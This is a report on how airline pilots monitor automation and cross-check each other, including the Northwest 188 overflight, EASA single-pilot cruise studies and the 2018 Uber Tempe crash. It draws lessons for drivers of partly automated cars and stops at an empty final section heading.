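Pilots who have little to do soon start talking about something other than the flight. The US "sterile cockpit" rule, which *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit* dates to 1981, forbids non-essential conversation and activity during taxi, take-off, landing and all other flight below 10,000 feet except cruise. During these phases, pilots may not eat meals or chat about holidays, and the cabin crew may not call them about routine matters. The Flight Safety Foundation suggests that airlines extend the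 restriction to the last 1,000 feet before any assigned altitude.

The rule is easy to understand, and cockpit voice recorders may capture a breach. It cannot stop pilots' minds from wandering, and silence may even encourage this. It also does not apply at cruising altitude, where a crew has the most time to become absorbed in something else.

Crew resource management trains crew members to share tasks, speak up and catch each other's errors. The set phrases depend on this training, because a first officer who notices an error still has to be willing to correct a captain. The pilot flying can make that easier by asking for correction in advance. In one example from the Flight Safety Foundation's guide, the pilot states a plan for the descent and adds, "Remind me to descend if it looks like I'm going to miss that target." Because the pilot has asked for the reminder, it is less likely to sound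 like criticism. The guide suggests replying, "Good catch, thanks."

Casner and Hutchins gave this kind of training much of the credit for the fall in airline crashes. But the Flight Safety Foundation found that classes covered how to set priorities and divide work between pilots, with little advice on how one person should move attention between several tasks. A driver has nobody to share the work with, so they would mainly need advice on moving their own attention.

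### What an observer saw on 60 flights

Dismukes and Berman studied how these procedures worked on ordinary flights. Berman, an airline pilot, sat in the spare cockpit seat for 60 flights at three airlines. He noted every deviation he saw from the airline's written procedures, however minor, and whether either pilot caught it.

He recorded 899 deviations, an average of 15 per flight. The table shows how often the crew caught and corrected them, or at least discussed them.

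| Type of deviation | Number | Share caught |
|---|---|---|
| Flying the aircraft and setting up its systems | 314 | 35% |
| Using checklists | 194 | 14% |
| Monitoring | 391 | 6% |
| All | 899 | 18% |

Dismukes and Berman estimate that pilots deviated in well under 1 percent of their opportunities to do so, since one airline's checklists alone contained 197 challenges and responses. In the flights they analysed for consequences, 89 percent of deviations had no visible effect beyond slightly weakening a safeguard. Another 9 percent put the aircraft in an undesired state, such as the wrong speed or heading.

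The low share caught is more worrying, although it also needs careful interpretation. Earlier researchers reported that crews caught 36 percent of errors on observed flights and 63 percent in a simulator. Berman counted smaller lapses, some of which a sensible colleague would let pass. He was the only observer, so nobody could check his judgements. He could see which way a pilot's head was turned, but not exactly where the pilot was looking.

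Catch rates varied widely by type of error. Crews caught 14 of the 18 errors made on the panel where pilots enter altitudes, headings and speeds. The pointing and confirming in the altitude procedure take place on this panel. Crews caught only one of 113 omitted verifications. A wrong setting soon makes the aircraft do something odd, but a missed check usually has no visible effect.

The "1,000 feet to go" call was late or missing 140 times. Many aircraft sound a chime at about the same point, and the Flight Safety Foundation notes that some pilots made the call only after hearing it. Waiting for the chime usually does no harm because the autopilot levels the aircraft off anyway. Other missed calls had fewer safeguards. On 11 approaches where the aircraft was not settled on the correct path and speed, the pilot monitoring left out required callouts, and eight of those aircraft were still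 unsettled after the point by which the crew should have abandoned the landing.

Monitoring captains caught 27.9 percent of the other pilot's deviations, while monitoring first officers caught 12.1 percent. Captains may have noticed more, but Dismukes and Berman think first officers also need more encouragement to challenge the captain. A first officer who points out every trivial lapse may make the cockpit tense, and a captain who does so may discourage the first officer from speaking freely. Crews on their first flight together made substantially more deviations.

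### Evidence from larger samples, eye tracking and accidents

Airlines have run similar observations on a much larger scale. The Flight Safety Foundation summarises more than 15,000 of them, in which observers rated about 78 percent of crews as good or outstanding at monitoring and cross-checking. Crews rated poor before take-off went on to mishandle an average of 2.1 errors per flight, compared with 0.7 for crews rated good. Outstanding crews did no better than good ones. Poor monitoring may not have caused the errors, because fatigue or overload could produce both. Observers may also give a crew a lower rating after seeing it mishandle an error.

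An observer in a spare cockpit seat can't see some monitoring failures, so Nadine Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens tracked the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots failed to check the mode display in about a third of mode changes. An experimenter played the other pilot, so the results mostly show what one pilot sees and misses without a normal colleague's help.

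During the climb, the researchers made the display show the wrong mode. About a third of the pilots never looked directly at it, and none reported the error, although the researchers had asked them to report anything unusual. On the approach, the signal that guides the descent to the runway failed. Thirty percent of the pilots noticed late, and another 30 percent never noticed.

Most of the pilots therefore looked at the wrong mode and still did not recognise it as wrong. Mumaw and Billman conclude more generally, in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness*, that looking at an indication may not ensure awareness of it. People are also sometimes aware of things they have not looked at directly. Reading a mode aloud adds some protection, because the speaker has to name it and the other pilot can disagree, but both must still know which mode should be displayed.

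In 1994, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reviewed 37 major US airline accidents between 1978 and 1990 in which the crew's actions had played a part. It found 302 errors, of which 23 percent were failures to monitor or challenge. At least one such failure occurred in 31 of the 37 accidents, or 84 percent.

The NTSB's review shows that in the accidents it covered, the second pilot often failed to stop an error that someone else had made. The review's percentage does not measure how often monitoring fails, because when a second pilot catches an error in time, there is no accident to include in the sample. The board also could not tell from the reports which pilots failed to notice an error and which noticed but kept quiet. Other reviews, using different sets of accidents, found monitoring problems in 29 to 63 percent of them.

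Air traffic controllers can also catch a flight crew's mistakes, because they follow the aircraft's path and query deviations from it. The Flight Safety Foundation's working group analysed 188 reports of monitoring errors at one US airline. The pilot monitoring eventually found the resulting error in a third of the cases, and air traffic control found it in another third. Drivers have no controller following their path.

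### Northwest 188 and the arithmetic of two checkers

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188, an Airbus A320 with 144 passengers, was flying from San Diego to Minneapolis. At cruising altitude, the two pilots got out their laptops and discussed the airline's new crew-scheduling system. They stopped responding to the radio for more than an hour, and neither controllers nor the airline's staff could reach them.

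Nobody had set the autopilot to descend, so it kept the aircraft at 37,000 feet. The aircraft flew more than 100 miles past Minneapolis. The pilots realised their mistake when a flight attendant called to ask when they would land. They turned back and landed safely, and the FAA revoked their licences. The NTSB concluded that unrelated conversation and activities had distracted them from monitoring the radio, the instruments and the flight's progress.

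The autopilot had worked properly, both pilots were qualified, and no emergency had overloaded them. The flight had two people to monitor it, but both were occupied with the same conversation.

If two pilots check independently, the chance that both miss an error is the product of their separate chances of missing it. For example, if each pilot misses 10 percent of errors, the first would miss 100 out of 1,000, and the second would miss ten of those 100.

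Now suppose that 50 of the 1,000 errors occur while the pilots are absorbed in the same conversation, and both miss all 50. Each pilot still misses 100 errors in total, so each misses 50 of the other 950, or about 5.3 percent. If they check those 950 independently, about three will get past both of them. Adding the second pilot therefore cuts the number of missed errors from 100 to about 53, rather than to the ten expected if the pilots had checked all 1,000 independently.

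These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the true overlap for airline crews. In general, the chance that both pilots miss an error equals the first pilot's chance of missing it multiplied by the second pilot's chance of missing it *when the first already has*. Anything that affects both pilots raises the second figure. Fatigue on a night flight can do this, and so can a shared expectation about what the display should show.

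Two checks are also less independent when they use the same source of information. In another report to NASA's system, an A320 first officer re-entered the take-off data after a change of runway and typed flap setting 1 instead of 3. The captain, with a hand on the flap lever, questioned the setting. The first officer glanced at the take-off data and confirmed the wrong figure, and they took off. The captain later wrote of watching the first officer enter the data, "thinking that I was verifying it at the same time". The Flight Safety Foundation defines cross-checking more strictly, as comparing separate, independent sources.

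Even an imperfect second pilot is valuable. In the invented example, the second pilot still prevents almost half of the missed errors. However, it would be a mistake to multiply the two pilots' error rates and treat the product as the crew's real error rate.

### What a car could borrow

Banks, Plant and Stanton point out in *Driving aviation forward* that the FAA has formally defined the roles of both pilots, but nobody has done the same for the driver of an automated car. SAE's levels require a Level 2 driver to supervise but give no procedure for doing so. Banks and Stanton have proposed three roles that a driver may take during a trip: driver driving, driver monitoring and driver not driving. Clearer names might help drivers understand the job, but each driver would still have no second person to share it with.

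The table sorts the cockpit practices by whether they need that person. The last column is a judgement about what seems possible, since the aviation evidence does not include tests of these practices in cars.

| Cockpit practice | Does it need a second human? | Possible version in a car |
|---|---|---|
| Separate flying and monitoring roles | Yes | None for a lone driver; a camera can watch for inattention |
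| Both pilots confirm a setting | Yes, for an independent check | Driver reads the set speed aloud; car compares it with the speed limit |
| Spoken mode change | No, though a listener can catch errors | Car announces the change, or driver says it |
| Deviation callout and takeover | Yes, if the automation has not detected the problem | Car warns or brakes for hazards that its sensors detect |
| Do-and-verify checklist | No, but a second reader makes it stronger | Short check before the driver switches the system on |
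| Sterile cockpit | No | Car or phone blocks messages in demanding conditions |
| Heavier monitoring in risky phases | No | Map-based reminder before a junction or roadworks |
| Crew resource management | Mostly | Driver asks a passenger to speak up |

Announcing mode changes aloud seems the easiest of these cockpit practices to adopt in cars. When a car stops steering but continues to control its speed, a short voice message is harder to miss than a small icon that changes colour, because the driver can hear it without looking at the dashboard. The car should speak only when the driver's duties change, since drivers would soon ignore a voice that comments on every adjustment.

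A check before engaging the automation would also suit a lone driver. The driver could confirm that the lane markings are clear, the weather is suitable and the phone is out of reach, then switch the system on and read its status aloud. For aircraft with one pilot, the FAA already advises operators to mount the most important checklists on the instrument panel and, where the aircraft allows it, to have the pilot touch each control while checking its position.

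Drivers would probably not keep this up for long if they had to rely on memory. Professional pilots omitted required checks even with an observer sitting behind them, and drivers have neither an observer nor an employer to enforce the procedure. The car should therefore do the parts it can do reliably, such as preventing the automation from engaging on the wrong type of road. The driver would then check the few things the car's sensors cannot, including their own fitness to supervise.

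Drivers can only partly adopt the pilots' practice of rationing attention. A map can show a motorway exit or a known work zone ahead, so the driver can put off a conversation until the car has passed it. But a driver in traffic has few stretches as forgiving as steady cruise, and a map won't show the stopped vehicle that appears when the car ahead swerves. Single-pilot flying offers some evidence about how people supervise automation without a colleague.

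In *The Chatty Co-Driver* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton proposed that an automated car should communicate with its driver somewhat as a good co-pilot would. They drew on aviation incidents and on the philosopher Paul Grice's principles of conversation. Grice held that a cooperative speaker is truthful, relevant and clear, and gives enough information but not too much. A car following those principles would tell the driver what it is doing and about to do, in terms relevant to the driver's next decision.

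Casner's experiment on perfunctory cockpit talk gives the proposal some support, but those conversations were between two people, and the pilots had to produce some of the words themselves. A driver can ignore a car's voice. According to *Human Factors of Automation in the Airline Cockpit*, designers had never explored a more interactive conversation between pilots and their automation, although the idea dates from 1990.

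A talking car also has the weakness of the two pilots who relied on the same take-off data. If the voice and the steering use the same sensors and software, they will tend to fail together. The voice could announce that lane centring has switched off, or that the car is about to slow for a bend, but it could not warn of a stopped lorry that the car had failed to detect. If its other announcements were correct, the driver might also be less likely to look for one.

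## What happens when one person supervises alone

Drivers lack an airline crew's second person, training and spare time, so comparing the two jobs cannot show which of these matters most. Some other supervisors have only some of the three.

| Supervisor | People watching | Training | Usual time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline crew in cruise | Two | Professional, with regular tests | Minutes |
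| Airline pilot alone in cruise (proposed) | One | The same | Minutes |
| Private pilot with an autopilot | Often one | Pilot's licence; experience varies widely | Minutes at altitude |
| Test driver of an automated car | One or two | A few weeks | Seconds |
| Driver of a Level 2 car | One | Ordinary driving licence | Seconds or less |

### Private and single-pilot flying

Private flying is part of general aviation, which covers most civil flying outside the airlines. The FAA put the US fatal accident rate for general aviation at 0.61 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal year 2025, down from 0.68 in 2024 and 0.71 in 2023. In August, the GAJSC, a joint safety committee of government and industry, estimated a rate of 0.52 for fiscal 2026 so far (GAJSC, 2026).

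Airlines have a far lower fatal accident rate than general aviation. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), reports 1.32 accidents of all kinds per million flights worldwide in 2025, and one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights from 2021 to 2025. The National Safety Council's *Airplane Crashes* reports that in 2024, US general aviation had 0.721 fatal accidents per 100,000 flight hours, while the major scheduled airlines had none.

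One year without a death is weak evidence of the underlying risk, so IATA's five-year figure is better for estimating the gap. Assuming for simplicity that an average airline flight lasts two hours, one fatal accident per 5.6 million flights is one per 11.2 million hours, or about 0.009 per 100,000 hours. The US general aviation rate for 2025 is nearly 70 times as high.

The second pilot may account for only a small part of that ratio. General aviation includes amateur-built aircraft, helicopters, balloons and sophisticated jets, according to the FAA's *General Aviation Safety* (2025). Most of its flights are recreational, but AOPA, the US association of aircraft owners and pilots, also lists flight training, medical transport and firefighting. Firefighting crews fly low over rough ground. Small aircraft spend more time in weather that an airliner would climb above, and many have only one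 engine and no protection against ice. The rates also combine flights with and without an autopilot, and include some with two pilots, such as lessons.

A fairer test would compare one pilot with two in the same aircraft. Cessna's older Citation business jets come close to allowing that comparison. Some models need two pilots under US rules, but from 1984 the FAA issued exemptions that let suitably trained people fly them alone. It ended the practice in September 2026. The FAA's *Notice of Policy Change and Rescission of Single-Pilot Training Exemptions* (2026) reports that over 18 years, jets flown alone under an exemption had accidents at about twice the rate of Citations designed for one pilot and flown by one.

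That comparison doesn't measure the value of a second pilot, because both groups flew alone. The FAA also calculated the rate per aircraft, not per hour flown, so busier aircraft would look more dangerous. Training also varied, and investigators found incomplete records, falsified checks, and required flight training that was done in a ground device. Of 14 exemption holders in one category of training provider, 13 lost their exemption or failed to get it extended.

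The head of the FAA, Bryan Bedford, later said that accident data for single-pilot Citations flown under the exemption were more than twice as bad as for two-pilot operations (AIN, *Bedford Agrees To Continue Cessna Citation Single-pilot Discussion*, 2026). This comparison is more useful because it varies the number of pilots, though people who fly alone may also have less training or make different trips. An owners' group has filed freedom of information requests for the data, according to *Legacy Citations Lose Single-Pilot Exemptions* (Ryan, 2026). Bedford has agreed to keep talking to the industry, which wants a route back to single-pilot flying through extra training and approved modifications.

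None of these figures measures how well a lone pilot monitors an autopilot. Researchers for the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reviewed the literature on pilot fatigue and found a lack of evidence about the effect of long periods alone in a cockpit. They then ran their own experiments, because manufacturers had proposed having airline pilots work this way.

### The proposal to leave one airline pilot in cruise

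On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that they can take turns resting while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed "extended minimum crew operations", in which an airliner would carry only two pilots and one would sleep during cruise while the other flew. A more ambitious plan, single-pilot operations, would have one pilot for the whole flight. European rules currently require two pilots on every jet airliner.

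Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025) assessed the first proposal in a report for EASA, *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*. One pilot would be in charge alone for about two to two and a half hours at a time. The autopilot would have to stay on throughout, and there could be no serious fault or foreseeable bad weather. The pilots would brief each other before and after each of these periods, and the one at the controls would wake the other if the workload became too high.

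Pilots already supervise alone for short periods. EASA's guidance allows one pilot to nap in the seat for up to 45 minutes, followed by a 20-minute wait before taking control. Under the proposal, one pilot would supervise alone for longer while the other slept outside the cockpit.

Having one pilot supervise alone is a good test of the second person's value because the pilot's training and, usually, the time to act stay the same. The project combined interviews, a large survey of pilots and two sets of simulator experiments. One set used an Airbus A320 simulator to study sleep, fatigue and boredom. The other, which EASA dates to September 2024, used an A350 simulator in Munich to test normal flight and failures.

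Lone pilots in the A320 experiment rated their workload as comfortable or lower and reported boredom throughout. Fatigue was the larger problem. Eighty percent of crews reported high fatigue, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep. Fatigue is also common with two pilots. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh, 2026) describes a survey by the European Cockpit Association, a pilots' body, in which nearly 77 percent of respondents reported microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Tired pilots may have been more willing to answer. In today's two-pilot cockpits, however, one pilot may still be awake when the other falls asleep.

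The A350 experiments included a medical emergency in the cabin. One pilot working alone chose the wrong diversion airport, and the crew corrected the error only after the resting pilot returned and they worked through the decision together. Pilots who foresaw the extra work and called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited. A lone supervisor therefore also has to decide when to ask for help, and has to do so before the situation becomes difficult.

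A pilot woken to help also needs time to recover, because people think less clearly for up to 35 minutes after waking. They also tend to overestimate how well they have recovered. Participants had trouble following the rule that the woken pilot should wait before joining in, and some thought it unrealistic in an emergency, especially if the captain was the one sleeping. Crews said they found it hard to work as a team again after an interrupted rest.

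The experiment found no drop in how well crews handled an engine fire after an interrupted rest. That is mildly reassuring, but few crews took part, and the second pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire started. A sudden loss of cabin pressure would be harder to handle. At 35,000 feet, people typically have 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, a sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand the problem and put on an oxygen mask.

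Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently show that the proposal would be as safe as flying with two pilots. They singled out three obstacles: detecting when a pilot has become incapacitated, replacing the second pilot's checks, and the slow recovery from sleep. A more basic difficulty is that a pilot alone at the controls can't go to the toilet, which healthy pilots do about every two hours.

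The manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems meant to support a lone pilot, so nobody could judge how well those systems would work. The conclusion therefore stops short of finding that one pilot is unsafe. AIN (2025) reported in June that EASA would need more research and new technology before it could recommend going ahead. The agency paused its work on the rules. AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops* lists some of what the agency wants first, including systems that manage the pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health and warn of security threats.

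Manufacturers argue that existing automation makes long periods of single-pilot cruise feasible, and that new equipment and procedures can make up for the missing pilot. After the pause, AFM.aero (2025) expected Airbus to continue its research. Pilot unions oppose single-pilot cruise outright. The European Cockpit Association argues in a position paper that safety tends to suffer when economic gain or innovation becomes the main goal. According to FLYER, the association welcomed EASA's findings but considered the idea stalled only "for the time being".

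In December 2026 the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) brought cabin crew, air traffic controllers and ground staff into the pilots' campaign. ITF's *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight* quotes Jason Ambrosi, president of the US pilots' union ALPA, as saying "Two pilots check each other's work, share the load when things go wrong". The simulator results support his description, though unions also have an interest in protecting jobs. The unions also call the proposal cost-cutting. Rutten and colleagues expected no savings unless regulators let crews work longer hours, and they found no sign that regulators planned to.

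### The 2018 crash in Tempe

Test drivers of automated cars have much less time to react than pilots. Unlike ordinary drivers, they are paid and trained for the job, and some work in pairs. Less than five months before one of its cars killed a pedestrian, Uber's test programme in Tempe, Arizona, went from two people per car to one. The account below follows the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

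Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two operators in each self-driving car. One sat behind the wheel and watched the road, ready to take over. The other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's planned path and noting anything unusual. Uber then gave both jobs to the driver and fitted a tablet that made the notes easier to enter. The change let the company run more cars. Fortune (2019) noted that other developers, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people.

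The operator in the crash had started her training in the passenger-seat role and switched to working alone that October. Uber's course lasted at least three weeks. Trainees practised on a closed track with motorised dummies that stepped into the road, and learned to keep their hands just off the wheel and a foot above the brake. She had completed the test route 73 times with the car driving itself.

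On the evening of 18 March 2018, the operator supervising an automated test car alone was streaming a television show on her phone, which she had placed near the bottom of the centre console. She spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. On an earlier pass along the same stretch of road, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. At 9:58 p.m., Elaine Herzberg was walking a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk, as the car approached at about 45 miles an hour.

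| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives itself around a bend | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 3.9 | Enters the straight; Herzberg has just reached the lane to its left | Still looking down |
| 1.2 | Determines that a collision is imminent and holds back its brakes | Still looking down |
| About 1 | Still holding back | Looks up |
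| 0.2 | Finishes the delay but does not brake hard | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Continues towards Herzberg | Starts to steer left |
| 0 | Hits Herzberg at 39 miles an hour | |

The car's sensors detected Herzberg in good time, but its software failed to identify her or predict her path. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Each time the classification changed, it treated her as a new object and ignored her earlier positions. Uber had not programmed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, although operators routinely encountered people doing so.

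Uber had also made the operator responsible for emergencies. Its engineers had the system wait one second when a hazard called for hard braking, to avoid braking for false alarms. If the car could no longer avoid the collision after that second, the system was not designed to brake hard to reduce the force of the impact. Volvo, which built the car, had fitted automatic emergency braking, but Uber had switched it off during automated driving because of possible radar interference. Tests and simulations later suggested that Volvo's system would have prevented the crash or reduced the speed of impact.

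The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and begin to respond. Maximum braking within 1.9 seconds of entering the straight would have stopped the car before it reached her. The board found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. It ruled out fatigue, lack of driving experience and lack of knowledge of the system.

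Investigators also blamed Uber's oversight. The test division had no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Cameras recorded its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone had reported a possible breach. Through these reviews, Uber still caught 18 operators breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. She had a clean disciplinary record and had earned a performance reward.

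After eighteen cases in under a year, Uber should have realised that its problem was bigger than one careless employee. The NTSB concluded that the company had failed to recognise the risk of automation complacency or guard against it. Other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross where she did, possibly while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of testing.

### Would a second operator have prevented it?

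The NTSB found that removing the second operator had given the driver more to do and taken away a safeguard. A second operator could have spotted the hazard, and their presence would have reminded the driver of her duties.

It is less certain that a second operator would have spotted the hazard in time. The second operator's main task involved a laptop, so that person might also have been looking down. Even someone watching the road would have had to see Herzberg, realise that neither the car nor the driver was reacting, and shout. The driver would then have had to look up and brake, all within about four seconds.

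The show, however, had been streaming for more than 40 minutes, so a colleague in the next seat would have had plenty of time to notice it and object, or to report it afterwards. Uber encouraged operators to report each other's breaches, but nobody had reported this one, and an operator who works alone has no witness. A second operator would have been no help if they had watched the show too, since two people can be distracted together, as the pilots of Northwest 188 were.

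In a 1971 simulator experiment that Rutten and colleagues cite, pilots took between 30 seconds and four minutes to notice that a colleague had become subtly incapacitated, with an average of 90 seconds. That is often soon enough to save an aircraft at cruising altitude, but far too slow for a car with a person already in the road ahead. A second person in a car helps most by keeping the driver attentive before a hazard appears.

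### Test fleets and robotaxis after Tempe

Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018 with two operators in each car. The driver no longer had to make notes. A new camera system alerted drivers who looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. Operators received more training on distraction, emergency manoeuvres and how to communicate with each other. Uber also turned Volvo's emergency braking back on, and at first limited its tests to a one-mile loop at up to 25 miles an hour. The NTSB welcomed the second operator and the live monitoring as a first step. Because Uber changed so much at once, nobody could tell from its later record how much the second operator contributed.

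The NTSB also asked the US road safety regulator to make companies submit a safety assessment before testing, and to check that the companies had adequate plans for monitoring operators. These submissions were voluntary in 2019. The board wanted Arizona to require companies to submit an application explaining how they would manage inattentive operators. These recommendations covered the whole system of supervision and did not specify how many people should be in a car.

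Robotaxi companies have since moved the human supervisor out of the driver's seat. When Tesla opened its service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in the front passenger seat. By then Waymo was already carrying paying passengers with no employee on board, while remote staff responded when a car requested guidance. Companies revise these arrangements often, but neither of the 2025 versions recreates an airline crew. A monitor in the passenger seat has no steering wheel and works alone. A remote adviser who responds to requests doesn't watch the road continuously, so the car has to detect emergencies itself.

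### Why a passenger is not a second supervisor

Most drivers of partly automated cars will never have a paid colleague, but many carry passengers who might fill part of that role, and aviation has considered using cabin crew in a similar way. One manufacturer suggested that cabin crew could check on a lone pilot regularly, and EASA's guidance already describes such checks for when one pilot naps. Rutten and colleagues thought that visits about every 15 minutes could reveal a pilot who had collapsed, and might relieve boredom. They doubted that visitors would recognise subtler problems such as confusion, particularly if they asked the same questions each time. A pilot who fell ill just after a visit would also go unnoticed until the next one.

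Cabin crew are trained and have a duty to check on the pilots. A car passenger is present for the whole journey but usually has neither the training nor the duty, and may be a young child, asleep or looking at a phone. Few passengers know what the car is supposed to do, so they can't easily tell an error from normal behaviour, and they have no brake pedal. They will also reasonably assume that a driver facing the road is paying attention, and talking to the driver may be a distraction.

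The FAA counts a companion with some flying experience as the second pilot only if they have trained for that role in that aircraft. In December 2025, a Citation II that required two pilots crashed at Statesville, North Carolina, killing all seven people aboard. Ryan reports that the pilot's son, for example, was on the flight and held a private pilot's licence, but was not qualified as the required second-in-command. Investigators have not determined the cause, so the crash is not evidence that a qualified second pilot would have saved the flight.

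Passengers can still do the slower part of the job. They need no training to notice that a driver is watching television, and they can object, which nobody was there to do in Tempe. This works only if the passenger is willing to speak up and the driver is willing to listen to someone with no authority over them.

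## Training, practice and the loss of skill

People need some understanding of how automation works to notice that it is about to make a mistake. Airlines spend months teaching pilots this and then keep testing them on it, while drivers get very little training or testing of this kind.

### What a pilot must complete, and what a driver must

In the United States, both pilots of an airliner need an airline transport pilot certificate, which normally requires 1,500 hours of flying, though some military pilots qualify with 750. In Europe, a first officer can start with about 200 hours. After that, training is similar in both places. New pilots study their aircraft type in a classroom, train in a simulator, and pass a test that includes failures too dangerous to rehearse in the air. They then fly passengers under the supervision of an instructor or check pilot, for about 25 hours on a US jet,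 before flying with ordinary colleagues.

The tests continue for as long as the pilot flies. A US captain normally returns to the simulator every six months and a first officer at least once a year, although many airlines follow FAA-approved programmes with other intervals. European airlines check their pilots every six months. *Simulation training in radiation oncology* contrasts this continuing training with the one-off approach in that field, which is also how drivers are trained.

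In 2026, an ordinary licence is enough to drive a Level 2 car in both the United States and Europe, with no separate test on the automation. A revised EU directive on driving licences, adopted in October 2025, requires new drivers to know about driver assistance systems. Member states have several years to apply it, and people who already hold a licence will not have to take the new test. According to *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, about 28 percent of newly registered vehicles worldwide already had partial automation in 2024.

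Hi-Drive (2025), a European research project on automated driving, drew up a fuller curriculum of theory, track and road practice, and simulator sessions, and offered public training at five locations. But Greatbatch, Young and colleagues (2025) report in *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* that most people learn mainly by trial and error. The 23 experienced US users of Level 2 systems interviewed for *Exploring the learning strategies of drivers* had mostly learned the same way.

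Trial and error teaches people about faults that occur often. Zhang, Kim and Brennan (2025), in *Effects of Training Content and Approach on Drivers' Understanding of and Performance*, cite a road test by the American Automobile Association (AAA) in which Level 2 systems went wrong about once every eight miles. Nearly three-quarters of those incidents involved lane keeping. A driver will soon learn that the car sometimes wanders in its lane, but may drive for years before meeting a stopped vehicle that the car fails to detect. Drivers can't safely learn about that kind of failure by trial and error.

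New owners of cars with adaptive cruise control understood the system better after six months, according to the AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Longer Term Exposure and Drivers Mental Models of ADAS Technology* (2022). They knew more than people who had received only nominal training, but less than a highly trained group.

### Emergencies with and without warning

Simulator checks use standard scenarios, so pilots often know which failure is coming. In 2013, Casner and two airline pilots, Richard Geven and Kent Williams, tested how well pilots use the same skills without that warning. *How prepared is your pilot to deal with an emergency?* (2015), a news release about the experiment, traces the concern behind it to several recent fatal crashes in which pilots had not applied what they had learned in training.

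*A narrative review of the interconnection between pilot acute stress, startle, and surprise effects* describes a study in which eighteen pilots faced an aerodynamic stall (a loss of lift from the wings), wind shear near the ground and an engine failure on take-off. Each event was presented both in the form familiar from training and as a surprise. The pilots took longer to respond to the surprises and carried out the procedures less correctly. Rehearsal still has value, since an engine failure on take-off is a real danger and looks much the same each time, but passing a scripted test shows only part of the skill a pilot needs in an emergency.

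Pilots may not respond correctly to a stall even after a briefing on what to do. *Evaluation of Stall Models for Training* describes a scenario in which fewer than a quarter of airline pilots strictly followed the stall recovery procedure from their briefing, and fewer than half kept the nose-down input until the stall warning stopped. US airlines have had to train pilots to recover from full stalls since 2019. More broadly, the Flight Safety Foundation notes that crews routinely practise engine failures, fires and loss of cabin pressure, while the critical events in recent accidents have tended to be highly unusual.

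Instructors cannot rehearse every unusual event, but they can make practice less predictable. Researchers in the Netherlands gave 20 airline pilots about half an hour of practice with engine and rudder failures in a simulated light aircraft. Ten repeated each failure several times in a row, knowing beforehand what would fail and how to respond. The other ten practised the failures in mixed order, with varied timing and wind, and at first knew only that something would go wrong.

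All 20 pilots then flew a circuit in which one engine lost power and the rudder later became much less effective, a combination they had not practised. Nine of the ten pilots with varied practice landed on the runway, compared with two of the ten with predictable practice. The varied group had been slower to identify some failures during practice, so an instructor who judged by practice alone might have chosen the worse method. The final test came soon after the practice, so the experiment does not show how long the advantage lasts.

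A driving course could use the same idea. If an instructor always announces that the car is about to drift, the learner practises responding to the instructor. A better course would vary the fault and its timing, on a closed track or in a simulator, and include drives on which nothing goes wrong.

### Which flying skills fade

Simulator sessions give pilots practice at emergencies, but the autopilot takes away much of their practice at ordinary flying. In a 2014 experiment, Casner, Geven and colleagues had 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots fly with different parts of the automation switched off. They expected hand-eye skills and mental skills to differ. In 1971, other researchers had found that people who stopped flying for four months kept most of their ability to handle the controls but lost much of their grasp of procedures.

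The table shows some of the results. An error is a deviation large enough to matter in operation, such as 300 feet from an assigned altitude.

| Task | Errors |
|---|---|
| Hold the course by hand on arrival, with steering cues | 0 of 48 attempts |
| Hold the course by hand on arrival, without cues | 1 of 48 attempts |
| Tune a radio beacon for navigation | 1 of 16 pilots |
| Fly the published heading after abandoning a landing | 6 of 16 pilots |
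| Identify the point at which to abandon the approach | 7 of 16 pilots |
| Keep to the assigned altitude with a faulty altimeter | 12 of 16 pilots |

Pilots' hand-eye skills had declined slightly. They missed more speed targets on arrival when they flew by hand, though the difference was not statistically significant. They had more trouble keeping track of their position and working out what to do next. Without the flight management computer, only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and the climb away from the runway with no significant navigation error.

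The altimeter failure shows that a pilot can notice a problem without dealing with it. The researchers had disabled the warnings that normally identify such faults. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but five did not visibly check the cockpit's other altimeters, and all five strayed from their altitude. Pilots who said they sometimes practised puzzling instrument readings in their airline's recurrent training did no better than the rest. Casner, Geven and colleagues suggest that such practice may cover only a few familiar failures.

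These results show which skills were weak, but not how far each had declined, because nobody had tested these pilots before they began using automation. On a normal flight, the other pilot would also have caught some of the errors, but here the pilot in the other seat again gave no advice.

Steering and braking are hand-eye skills, and most owners of Level 2 cars still drive by hand in town, so these skills may last fairly well. Keeping track of nearby traffic and anticipating what it will do is closer to the mental skills that had weakened in the pilots. New drivers may be at greater risk. The pilots had learned to fly by hand thoroughly before they used automation, and Casner, Geven and colleagues warn that their findings may not hold for people without that grounding. Someone who starts using Level 2 soon after passing the driving test may never learn to drive by hand as thoroughly.

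### What Casner and Hutchins would teach drivers

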